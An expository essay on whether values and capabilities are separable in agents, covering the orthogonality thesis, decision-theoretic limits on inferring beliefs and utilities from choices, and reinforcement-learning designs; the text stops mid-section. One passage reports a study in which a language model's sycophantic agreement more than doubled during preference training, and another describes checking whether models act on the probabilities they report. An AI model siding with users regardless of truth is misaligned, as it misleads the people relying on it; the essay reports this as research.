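# Are values and capabilities separate in learned agents?

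## What it would mean for values and capabilities to be separate

An agent is anything that acts to bring about outcomes, such as a person, a rat in a maze, or a program that plays chess. People usually describe an agent by what it wants and what it can do, and assume that either could change without the other. For example, a burglar and a locksmith may be equally skilled with locks but use that skill for different ends. Much of the argument about artificial intelligence makes the same assumption about machines, but it is an open question whether wants and abilities are separate in this way in brains and trained neural networks.

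The best-known version of this view is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a possible mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If the thesis is a good guide to real systems, we can't infer a machine's goals from its growing ability. The question also affects how developers test their models. A developer who trains a model to write better code can expect its honesty to stay the same if they think values and skills are separate, but has to check whether it changed if they think the two are entangled.

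In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He adds that an intelligence without values to tell it what is relevant would have too many options to consider. The first argument is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, because Bostrom is talking about agents that could exist and Heylighen is talking about one existing family of systems. Much of the disagreement in this area also comes from each side using a different meaning of "separate".

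### The terms

Here an agent's *values* are what it wants for its own sake, as revealed by its choices when means, knowledge and skill stay fixed. These must stay fixed because they also affect choices. A man who takes the bus because he cannot drive, for example, has not shown a preference for buses. Heylighen similarly defines values as systematic preferences. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, "value" instead means a prediction of how much reward or success will follow from the agent's present situation. That prediction is called a *value estimate* here.

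In reinforcement learning, "value" means an estimate of how well things will go from here, and it can change while what the agent wants stays the same. Suppose a woman is walking to her favourite noodle shop and a friend tells her that it has closed. Her estimate of how good the next hour will be drops, but she likes noodles as much as before. Similarly, suppose a program plays noughts and crosses using a stored estimate of its chance of winning from each position. When its opponent blunders, the estimate for the new position might be 0.9, up from 0.5 for the previous one, but the program's goal is still to win. So a brain region or network component that tracks value in this sense may reveal nothing about what the agent wants.

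*Reward* is the signal that determines which behaviour a learning process reinforces, so actions that earn a high reward become more likely. The trained agent may not want reward itself, and the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives a test for whether it does. Suppose a trainer rewards an agent for eating pizza. The agent is a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. An agent that chooses the pizza wants something other than reward, even though it learned from reward.

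*Capability* is how well an agent can bring about whatever outcomes it aims at, across tasks. Bostrom's "intelligence", meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, is nearly the same thing. A *world model* is the agent's internal information about how situations follow from one another and from its actions. A *planner* is the process that uses this information to work out where each action would lead and picks the action with the best result. A *policy* is the rule that maps a situation to an action, whether the agent stores the rule or computes it on the spot.

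### Two agents at a doorway

Suppose an agent stands in a doorway. The room on the left has food, and the room on the right has a book. The agent contains two small tables.

| World model | Reward table |
|---|---|
| left → food | food = 1 |
| right → book | book = 0 |

The planner looks up where each action leads and how that result scores, then takes the action with the higher score. Left leads to food, which scores 1, and right leads to a book, which scores 0, so the agent goes left. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes this general type of agent, which learns one record of where actions lead and another of how rewarding the results are. In the paper's notation, the value estimates are *Q*(doorway, left) = 1 and *Q*(doorway, right) = 0.

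If we now swap the scores, so that the book is worth 1 and the food 0, the agent goes right. The swap leaves the world model and the planner unchanged, and the agent still has the information it would need to find food. Its behaviour changes, and so do the value estimates, which the planner recomputes from the two tables each time.

If we instead keep the original scores and swap the contents of the rooms, the value estimate for going left falls from 1 to 0 once the agent has corrected its world model, while the score for food stays at 1. What the agent wants is stored only in the table of scores, whereas the value estimate also depends on the world model.

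In a *factored agent*, the world model, planner and values are distinct parts, and an engineer can replace any one of them without changing the others. We can't assume that the trained agents of practical interest have this structure.

A second agent stands in the same doorway and contains a single line, *in the doorway, go left*. A trainer may have produced that line by rewarding the agent for reaching food. From outside, the agent looks just like the first one, but it has no score to swap. If the trainer starts rewarding books instead of food, the agent will keep turning left until further training overwrites the line. If the line is then changed to *go right*, nothing inside the agent determines whether it now wants books or now expects food on the right. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* likewise points out that a policy learned directly from reward A may be very bad once the reward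 is B.

The same animal can be either kind of agent at different times. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its consequences and the animal wants those consequences at the moment of choice. A habit is an action that past reinforcement has stamped in, regardless of what its result is worth now. The standard way to tell them apart is to devalue the outcome. In the maze version that *Place vs. Response Learning* describes, experimenters pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill, then watch whether it still runs to where the food was. If it does, they class the running as a habit. Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, conclude that a habit steers an animal properly only in the motivational states in which it learned the habit, so a habit of going left that serves a hungry agent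 well is useless to one that wants to read.

### Five tests

"Separate" can mean at least five things, and each gives a test that an agent may pass or fail.

- **Description.** Does the agent's behaviour fix one way of dividing it into values on one side and knowledge and skill on the other?
- **Storage.** Do different parts of the agent carry its values and its capabilities?
- **Dissociation.** Can someone alter either one and leave the other intact?
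- **Development.** When the agent learns one, does the other stay where it was?
- **Possibility.** Could someone build an agent with any combination of the two?

The factored agent passes the storage test, since it has two tables, but fails the description test. Let *m* be +1 if the agent's map puts food on the left and the book on the right, and −1 if it puts them the other way round. Let *w* be +1 if the agent wants food and −1 if it wants the book. The agent goes left whenever *m* × *w* = +1, which is true both of an agent with a correct map that wants food and of an agent with a mistaken map that wants the book. Someone who sees only which way the agent turns can therefore work out *m* × *w*, but not *m* or *w* separately.

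If values and capabilities were separate, knowing an agent's policy and one of the two would be enough to infer the other. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes this relation for agents in general, in terms of policies, goals and world models. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

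An agent can also fail on storage but still allow dissociation. For example, an agent might store its map *m* and its want *w* only as their sum *x* = *m* + *w* and their difference *y* = *m* − *w*. With a correct map and a taste for food, it holds *x* = 2 and *y* = 0. When it acts, it recovers the map as (*x* + *y*)/2 and the want as (*x* − *y*)/2. Each stored number mixes knowledge and desire, so the agent fails on storage. Yet an engineer who knows the encoding can set *x* = 0 and *y* = 2, which changes the want from food to the book and leaves the map at +1. Neural networks often spread information over many units in a similar way, so finding two functions in the same units does not rule out changing one alone.

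The opposite case is an agent that stores its values and its world model in separate tables, but deletes from the world model anything that scores zero. If the score for books is set to 0, the agent deletes the entry for the right-hand room, where the books are. If the score is then set back to 1, the agent wants a book but doesn't know where to find one. Its values and capabilities are separate in storage but not dissociable, because changing what it wants damages what it can do.

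The development test uses the plain factored agent again, but with the contents of the rooms swapped so that the food is now on the right. A trainer rewards the agent for turning right, intending to correct its map. A corrected map would make the agent turn right, but an agent that kept the old map and came to prefer books would also turn right and be rewarded. If training depends only on which way the agent turns, it does not favour the change the trainer intended. So an agent can have separate parts, each of which an engineer could edit by hand, and still fail the development test because training changes both.

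The doorway example easily meets the possibility sense of separateness. There are two layouts and two wants, and a programmer could write an agent for each of the four combinations in a few minutes. Stored rules work equally well here, since a programmer could make an agent that reliably gets the book by giving it the rule *go right*. An agent that fails on storage and dissociation is therefore no counterexample to the claim that any combination is possible. Bostrom attaches only weak conditions to that claim, one being that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations.

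### Building for any goal, and switching goals

*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes two kinds of separation. Design-time separation means that engineers could construct an agent for any goal they liked. Run-time separation means that a single agent can change goals while it is running. The stored rules have only design-time separation, because someone can write *go left* or *go right*, but the running agent has only one destination. The factored agent has both kinds, but it must keep a record of books even while it is looking for food. Bostrom's thesis needs only design-time separation, and he notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

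Language models appear to be fairly flexible at run time, since a user can ask for a sonnet and then for a tax calculation. A reader commenting on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that these models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which for text written by people means roughly any goal a person might have. However, if an agent wants to do what people ask for its own sake, it can switch tasks to fetch a book on request without changing its values. Heylighen goes further and holds that language models have no goals of their own, only those they get from the user's prompt.

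Switching between many goals also puts a demand on what an agent contains. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, even if its designers never gave it one. They treat the agent as a policy that receives a goal as part of its input. Their procedure poses either-or goals to the agent and infers from each choice which alternative it has the better chance of achieving. From enough such choices they reconstruct the probability *p* that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

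√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

where *n* is the longest chain of sub-goals that the agent can handle and *δ* is the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. The proof assumes a finite, unchanging world that the agent can observe in full.

Suppose that going left leads to food only seven times in ten, and that the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as the best possible one. If it can manage chains of two sub-goals, the error may be as large as 0.68, which makes the estimate almost uninformative. If it can manage chains of 101, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent whose goals all fall due at the very next step need not contain such probabilities, because it will go left for food whether left works seven times in ten or nine times in ten, provided right is worse. The theorem concerns information that an observer could extract from the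 policy as a whole. It does not show that this information is stored in a separate part of the agent, so an agent that meets its conditions may still fail on storage.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which turns text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts with text prediction, in which the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but is poor at answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller collection of well-written answers. Next, in preference optimisation, a person or another model picks the better of two whole replies, and training makes replies like it more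 likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often mathematics or coding problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. All the training after text prediction is called post-training.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published a full record of one such process in *Olmo 3*, along with the data and the intermediate versions of the model. For the larger of their two model sizes, text prediction in its various forms took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The sequence of stages is not fixed. They also trained a variant by reinforcement learning straight after text prediction, and the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference optimisation when they want a model for reasoning or agentic work.

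These stages ordinarily all adjust the same weights, and none of them produces a reward table or a map. Lambert comes close to dividing them into training for values and training for skills in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he associates fine-tuning with format, preference optimisation with style and hard-to-state preferences, and reinforcement learning with performance on checkable tasks. But he adds that the preference stage also brings a small gain in capability.

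Side effects are therefore possible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user whether or not the user is right, more than doubled during the preference stage, although 125,000 of the training pairs only contrasted a large model's reply with a small model's. If a readiness to agree counts as a value, this is a failure on the development test.

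Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. According to what Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training draws out abilities that the model already had after text prediction. He now expects this view to hold only where post-training is light, because developers have begun using far more computing power for reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* stays closer to the elicitation view, arguing that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. The dispute is mostly about skills, but it matters for values too. If a model learns human attitudes along with facts from text prediction, as Heylighen holds, then it has already learned both together before post-training begins.

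## Whether behaviour alone reveals where beliefs end and values begin

The doorway agent makes only one choice, and seeing which way it turns is not enough to work out both its map and its wants. Economists have studied a version of this problem since at least the 1950s, mostly to learn what people believe from how they bet. They found that even a complete record of someone's choices can leave it unclear what that person believes and what they want.

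Their standard model is expected utility. It represents an agent's values as *utilities*, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. A *state* is a way the world might be, such as rainy or sunny. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. It picks the option with the highest total.

### Trading probability against utility

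Suppose a man is deciding whether to take an umbrella. He thinks rain and sun are equally likely, and his utilities are as follows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 4 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 8 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5, and leaving it has ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4, so he takes it.

His neighbour puts the odds of rain twice as high but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. She gives rain a probability of 2/3 and sun 1/3, and her utilities in the rain are 3 with the umbrella and 0 without it. Her expected utilities are 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4 = 10/3 with the umbrella and 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 8 = 8/3 without it. Both are two-thirds of the man's figures, so she takes an umbrella too.

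The same trick works for any number of states. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general form, which he credits to the economist Edi Karni. Let *π*(*s*) be the probability of state *s*, and let *u*(*x*, *s*) be the utility of outcome *x* in that state. Pick any positive number *a*(*s*) for each state, and define new probabilities and utilities:

*σ*(*s*) = *π*(*s*) *a*(*s*) / *Z*  and  *w*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*, *s*) / *a*(*s*)

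Here *Z* is the sum of *π*(*s*) *a*(*s*) over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, *a*(*s*) cancels and leaves *π*(*s*) *u*(*x*, *s*) / *Z*. Every option's expected utility is therefore divided by *Z*, so the options stay in the same order. In the umbrella case, *a* is 2 for rain and 1 for sun, so *Z* is 3/2.

Since *a* can be any positive number, the man's choice is compatible with almost any belief about the weather. He might be 99 per cent sure of rain and have rain utilities 99 times smaller, which gives expected utilities of 0.10 with the umbrella and 0.08 without.

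Also offering him a raincoat or a taxi would not help, because the cancellation happens separately in each state. Giving him evidence would not help either. Suppose both neighbours know that a forecast predicts rain on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of sunny ones. If it predicts sun, the man's probability of rain falls to 1/5 and the woman's to 1/3, and both leave their umbrellas at home. All of this assumes that their choices do not affect the weather.

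Some critics of the orthogonality thesis call this trade-off a duality between beliefs and values, and take it as a sign that the two are not neatly separate in agents. The result also holds for agents who care about what would have happened had they chosen differently. According to *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), their choices determine the product of probability and utility, but neither factor alone.

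Anyone who only wants to predict choices can use the products of probability and utility without separating the two, and Baccelli notes that some decision theorists do this. But sometimes the belief itself matters. In his main example, the wife of a surgeon called Mr Smith needs a dangerous operation, and she wants to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed so that she can decide whether to have it.

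### Prizes that are worth the same in every state

One could object that the neighbour's utilities are contrived, since everything is worth half as much to her when it rains. If a prize were worth the same in rain and sun, bets on it would reveal probabilities directly. For example, someone who would rather have $10 if it rains than $10 if it is sunny must think rain is more likely. The statistician Leonard Savage built his 1954 theory of choice on this idea, and *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) reports that nearly all methods for eliciting beliefs still depend on it.

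Choices cannot show that a prize is worth the same in every state, a problem known as *state-dependent utility*. Suppose Mr Smith's wife is having an operation that he thinks is as likely to succeed as to fail. If it fails, she will die and he will enjoy everything half as much, so a dollar will be worth half as much to him. He therefore bets like a man who values money equally either way and gives the operation a 2/3 chance of success. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but Savage's method would put his belief at 2/3 instead of 1/2.

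Some kinds of state-dependence do show up in behaviour. Baccelli also considers a Mr Smith who would become more cautious if his wife died, so that *x* dollars would be worth *x* to him if she lives but only √*x* if she dies. Suppose he can bet either on her death, which he gives a probability of ½, or on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and can happen only if she lives. For a $100 prize he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, because that bet is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth ½ × √100 = 5. For a $9 prize he prefers to bet on her death, because the values are then 1/10 × 9 = 0.9 and ½ × √9 = 1.5. This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms. If her death would instead make money worthless to him, his preference would not reverse, and his bets would suggest that he thinks her death is impossible.

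Tsakas makes the general point by distinguishing preferences from utilities. Bets can show that someone ranks prizes in the same way in every state, but this doesn't mean the prizes are worth the same amount to them in every state. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she gives recovery a probability of 90 per cent. If money would be worth three times as much to her with a healthy husband to share it, the same indifference implies a probability of 75 per cent.

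Savage knew about the problem and responded by describing the prizes more finely, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" count as different prizes. Baccelli objects that Savage's method then requires preferences about impossible options, such as receiving "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. Savage wrote to the game theorist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

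Later work recovers the belief by adding information. The approach Baccelli favours goes back to *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980), which aims to determine probabilities and utilities without assuming that preferences are related across states. In the version Baccelli explains, Mr Smith ranks imaginary lotteries that come with their own probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded". His own beliefs don't affect these rankings, so the rankings reveal his utilities, which can then be divided out of his ordinary bets to recover his beliefs. The drawback is that nobody ever faces some of these choices, because they require him to compare having one set of beliefs with having another.

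Tsakas's solution uses only ordinary bets. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife learns that he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once his health is known, she does not care which he received, so bets about the drug that pay out only if he recovers, or only if he does not, avoid the problem. Suppose these bets show that she would think it 60 per cent likely that he had the drug if he recovered and 20 per cent likely if he stayed paralysed. Her probability *p* that he recovers must then satisfy 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.5, so *p* is 0.75. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he recovers on the placebo is 0.6, which is also her probability of his recovery before the trial came up. This method works only if she believes the 50 per cent figure.

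A method that works in principle may still need more data than anyone has. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated agents for whom each prize had a fixed worth, then tried to recover their beliefs and utilities from their choices. At realistic sample sizes, the estimates of beliefs and utilities mostly traded off against each other. Replacing some of the choices with gambles that had stated probabilities, which should isolate the utilities, narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1 per cent. These figures depend on the design of the simulation, but they suggest that fitting a model to choices is a weak way to find the boundary between beliefs and values.

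### When the planner is unknown too

So far the observer has known how the agent turns beliefs and utilities into actions. Real people forget things, plan badly and have biases, so an observer has to work out their competence as well as their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this makes the problem much worse.

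They imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy and how the person's world works. The observer must split the policy into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. Here, *R* scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants, rather than a training signal. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) is the observed policy.

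Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might be a rule that produces that policy whatever the reward is. Suppose a man carries an umbrella on rainy days and leaves it at home on sunny ones. He may plan competently and want to be comfortable. He may be an anti-rational planner who wants to be uncomfortable and always picks the action that serves his wants worst. Or he may want nothing and follow the rule "umbrella on rainy days".

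Watching an agent in more environments does not by itself reveal what it wants, because an agent that wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it would behave identically everywhere. The problem is milder when the observer knows that the agent is competent. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in a known environment then determines the reward, except for adjustments that depend on the agent's location. For example, adding a bonus for arriving somewhere and an equal penalty for leaving does not change which route is best. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing a competent agent in enough different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity.

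The ambiguity matters if a machine is meant to infer what a person wants and then act on it. Whatever the machine does, the result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The usual rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data does little to rule out an anti-rational man with a taste for discomfort, even though that explanation sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. On this measure, the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. A program can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of every score and having the planner reverse it back, which takes a few extra characters.

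If a planner and a reward function fit an agent's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the agent's policy. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy. An explanation in which the agent follows that policy and wants nothing is only slightly more complex than the policy, so it is always close to the simplest explanation available.

They also argue that the explanation we would consider correct is more complicated than this, because it has to identify which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct account would have to specify how much of each price reflected wanting the item and how much reflected the digits, and explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture,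 but even if it is wrong, simplicity cannot distinguish a set of wants from its opposite.

One weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but they would need to know the correct explanation first. The results hold for languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

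### Assumptions that settle the split

An observer therefore has to make assumptions about what people tend to want or how well they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that an observer cannot infer them from behaviour alone. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

A common assumption is *noisy rationality*, the idea that people make random errors but are more likely to take an action the better it serves them. This rules out the anti-rational planner, but it leads to wrong conclusions about people whose errors are systematic. For example, if a man forgets his umbrella every Monday, his behaviour would wrongly suggest that he enjoys getting wet on Mondays.

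*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests watching people do tasks where the observer already knows what they want. The observer can learn from these tasks how people's goals lead to their behaviour, then use this to infer unknown goals in other tasks, provided people make similar mistakes in both.

Economists generally separate preferences from beliefs by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why economists infer preferences when a summary of behaviour would often predict just as well. In Denmark, taxes on new cars have long been very high and have barely varied, so past behaviour alone gives little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists instead inferred what Danish drivers want from a car and calculated what those drivers would do under other tax rates.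 The accuracy of these predictions depends on whether drivers do maximise expected reward given their beliefs.

Another option is to ask the agent what it believes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a way to check whether a language model acts on the probabilities it reports. If it does, then once we know the reported probability, other details of the situation should not help us predict how it will act. A model that reports a 50 per cent chance of rain in two conversations, but is more likely to recommend an umbrella in one of them, fails the check. Passing does not prove that the reported probability is the one the model acts on, because a model that consistently said 1/2 when it was acting on 2/3 would also pass.

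### Same behaviour, different contents

Values and beliefs are therefore not separate on the description test, because behaviour does not determine where one ends and the other begins. They may still be separate inside the agent. Baccelli stipulates what Mr Smith believes and then shows that bets fail to reveal it, which is a failure of measurement. Tsakas also assumes that people have actual beliefs, although he notes that much of the mathematical work on this problem treats a belief as just a parameter in a model of someone's choices.

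For some machines, we can tell beliefs from values by looking inside. Suppose an engineer builds two robots that make decisions like the two neighbours. One stores a probability of rain of 1/2 and the utilities 6, 4, 0 and 8, and the other stores 2/3 and the utilities 3, 4, 0 and 8. They make the same choices and respond to forecasts in the same way, but anyone who opens them up can see that the stored numbers differ. If the engineer changes the second robot's 2/3 to 1/2 but not its utilities, its expected utilities become 3.5 with the umbrella and 4 without, so it stops taking the umbrella, while the first robot, which already stores 1/2, still takes it.

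Revealing this difference required changing one stored number while holding the others fixed. A forecast could not have revealed it, because forecasts shift both robots' beliefs together. Nobody has labelled the corresponding numbers in a brain or a trained network, if they exist, so researchers have to look for them by recording from the system and altering parts of it.

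## How reinforcement-learning agents combine goals and skill

Engineers choose the parts of a reinforcement-learning agent, so they know in advance whether it will keep a separate record of its goal. Some designs let an engineer change the goal quickly, while in others the goal exists only as a pattern in the trained weights.

### Planning with a separate model and reward

The most factored design is the planner with two tables from the doorway example. A larger version has one network that predicts the result of each action, another that scores results, and a search procedure that compares plans. An engineer can still change its goal by replacing only the scoring network.

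The drawback is the amount of computation. An agent with four possible actions that looks ten moves ahead has 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences to compare before making a move. A good search procedure can skip most of them, but the agent has to search again at every step. Other designs avoid some of this work by storing the results of earlier learning, and what they store depends on the goal.

### Successor features

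In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that keeps its goal in a separate place even though it does not search. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of *features*, which are things the agent might come across, such as food and water. If *φ* lists the amount of each feature on a step and *w* lists the weights, the reward is *φ* · *w*, the sum of each amount multiplied by its weight. The weights represent the agent's goal.

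For each action, the agent learns how much of each feature it will collect if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. These expected totals are called *successor features* and written *ψ*. Later steps count for less, according to a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1:

*ψ*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *φ*₁ + *γφ*₂ + *γ*²*φ*₃ + …

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, and *φ*₁ lists the features on the first step. Because the weights are the same on every step, they can come outside the sum. The value estimate for an action is therefore

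*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *ψ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*

Suppose going left leads to 2 units of food and no water, and going right leads to 3 units of water and no food. A hungry agent might give food a weight of 1 and water 0.5, and a thirsty one might reverse these weights.

| | *ψ* (food, water) | *Q* when *w* = (1, 0.5) | *Q* when *w* = (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Right | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 3 |

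The agent goes left when it is hungry and right when it is thirsty. It can switch without further learning, because it only has to multiply the same *ψ* by a different *w*.

The separation is imperfect. Barreto and colleagues point out that a weight can represent how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is. If half of the water sources dried up, an engineer could halve the weight on water, although the agent would be as thirsty as before. The weights would then reflect a belief about how available water is as well as a desire for it, much as probabilities and utilities can trade off in the umbrella example.

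The successor features also depend on what the agent wanted when it learned them, because they assume that it will keep following its usual policy. Suppose the left-hand path leads to a second fork, with 2 units of food on one side and 3.5 units of water on the other. While the agent was hungry, the food was worth 2 and the water 1.75, so it learned to turn towards the food, and *ψ* for going left became (2, 0). Once it is thirsty, its best plan is to go left and take the water, which is now worth 3.5. But *ψ* does not include that water, so the agent goes right and gets 3. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that changing *w* shows how well an existing policy would do at a new task, but finding a better policy takes a further step.

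One such step is to store several policies, each with its own successor features, and take the action that scores highest under any of them. If the agent had also learned a policy while thirsty, that policy's *ψ* for going left would be (0, 3.5), and the agent would now go left. Barreto and colleagues proved that, when the stored estimates are accurate, this does at least as well as every stored policy, though it may still miss a plan that none of them contains.

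Newer versions train one policy that takes the goal as an input. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes agents that turn a new reward function into a short list of numbers and act on it without more learning or planning. An agent that relies on successor features can only have goals that its features can express. For example, if the features are food and water, no choice of weights will make the agent look for a book.

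### Models that predict only reward, value and policy

MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, plans with a model of the world trained around a single goal. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), training improves only the model's predictions of reward, value and policy, so its internal state does not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. If an agent were rewarded only for food, a model trained this way could treat a book and an empty shelf the same.

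The underlying idea is *value equivalence*: a model is good enough if it gives the right value estimates for the policies the agent needs to compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models qualify as the range of policies and value estimates grows, until only the true model is left. A model built for a narrow purpose can therefore be wrong about much of the world.

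In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how narrow MuZero's model is. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Each agent's model predicted reward well for the first few steps of the agent's own behaviour, but did worse further ahead and on action sequences the agent was unlikely to take.

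The researchers then searched for good moves with these models but without the trained policy, which normally suggests moves to try. The search worked to some extent on the pole task, though much less well than a search with the true rules, and failed completely on the other two tasks. The researchers kept the goal the same throughout. But a new goal usually calls for actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model is least reliable for those actions, so a MuZero agent probably could not switch goals just by getting new scores.

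### Goals built into the weights

A Q-learning agent stores only a value estimate for each action in each situation, not a model of its environment. After every action, it moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the best action available next.

The hungry agent expects 2 units of food on the left and gives food a weight of 1. A Q-learning agent in its place would store only the product, 2, which could equally stand for 4 units of something with a weight of 0.5. If the trainer changes the reward, the Q-learning agent has no weight to adjust and has to correct its estimates by trial and error. An agent trained directly as a policy may store only which action to take, without any estimates.

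Real systems often use one large network instead of a table, and nobody labels which of its weights reflect the reward and which reflect the world. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* adds that such a network learns only what helps it earn its training reward and ignores other information, which therefore can't be recovered from the network if the goal changes.

### Whether full separation costs too much

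The essay's author, Beren Millidge, argues that engineers have good reason to prefer merged designs. His argument has four main premises.

1. An agent that can switch to any goal has to learn and keep information that is useless for its current goal, because another goal might need it.
2. It also has to plan afresh at each step, because a stored policy or value estimate serves only the goal it was learned for.
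3. It cannot specialise in ways that suit one kind of problem.
4. Many agents only ever do one task or a few similar ones, so they gain little from being able to switch.

He concludes that full separation is one extreme of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that we should not expect it by default. He thinks this trade-off explains why people and neural networks both separate these components only partially.

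The second premise is too strong as a general rule, because agents with successor features can change goals without planning. These agents have other drawbacks, such as extra training and a limited range of goals. The fourth premise fits a program that plays one game better than it fits an assistant that people use for many unrelated tasks. Millidge himself leaves open how quickly the resources needed grow with the range of goals.

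Several readers objected that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. Millidge's argument is about the separation of values and capabilities at run time, which he suggested might be called "well factoredness", so it does not affect Bostrom's thesis.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a recoverable world model, which is relevant to the first premise. A specialist can save effort by ignoring whatever its task does not require, but a general agent of any design can ignore little, because it needs to know how the world works to reach its goals. The proof requires competence at only a small set of either-or goals, yet an agent with that competence has enough information, in principle, to plan for goals it was not trained on.

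Another experiment tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer chains of sub-goals.

The original proof covers only agents that never act at random and can observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. If the agent may act at random, the recovered model is less precise. In the earlier example of an action that works seven times in ten, the error bound with chains of 101 sub-goals rises from about 0.07 to about 0.11.

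Neither theorem settles how an agent stores and uses this knowledge, which is what most of Millidge's argument is about.

### What actors and critics learn

Many reinforcement-learning agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates value. During training, the critic's estimate shows whether things went better or worse than expected, a signal that many neuroscientists also attribute to dopamine. One might guess that the critic holds the agent's values and the actor holds its skill.

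*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) reports a different division. The actor and critic often share the layers that turn an image into a *representation*, a set of numbers that summarises what the agent sees. The researchers compared this shared design with a decoupled one, in which the actor and critic each learn their own representation. They tested both on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with automatically generated levels.

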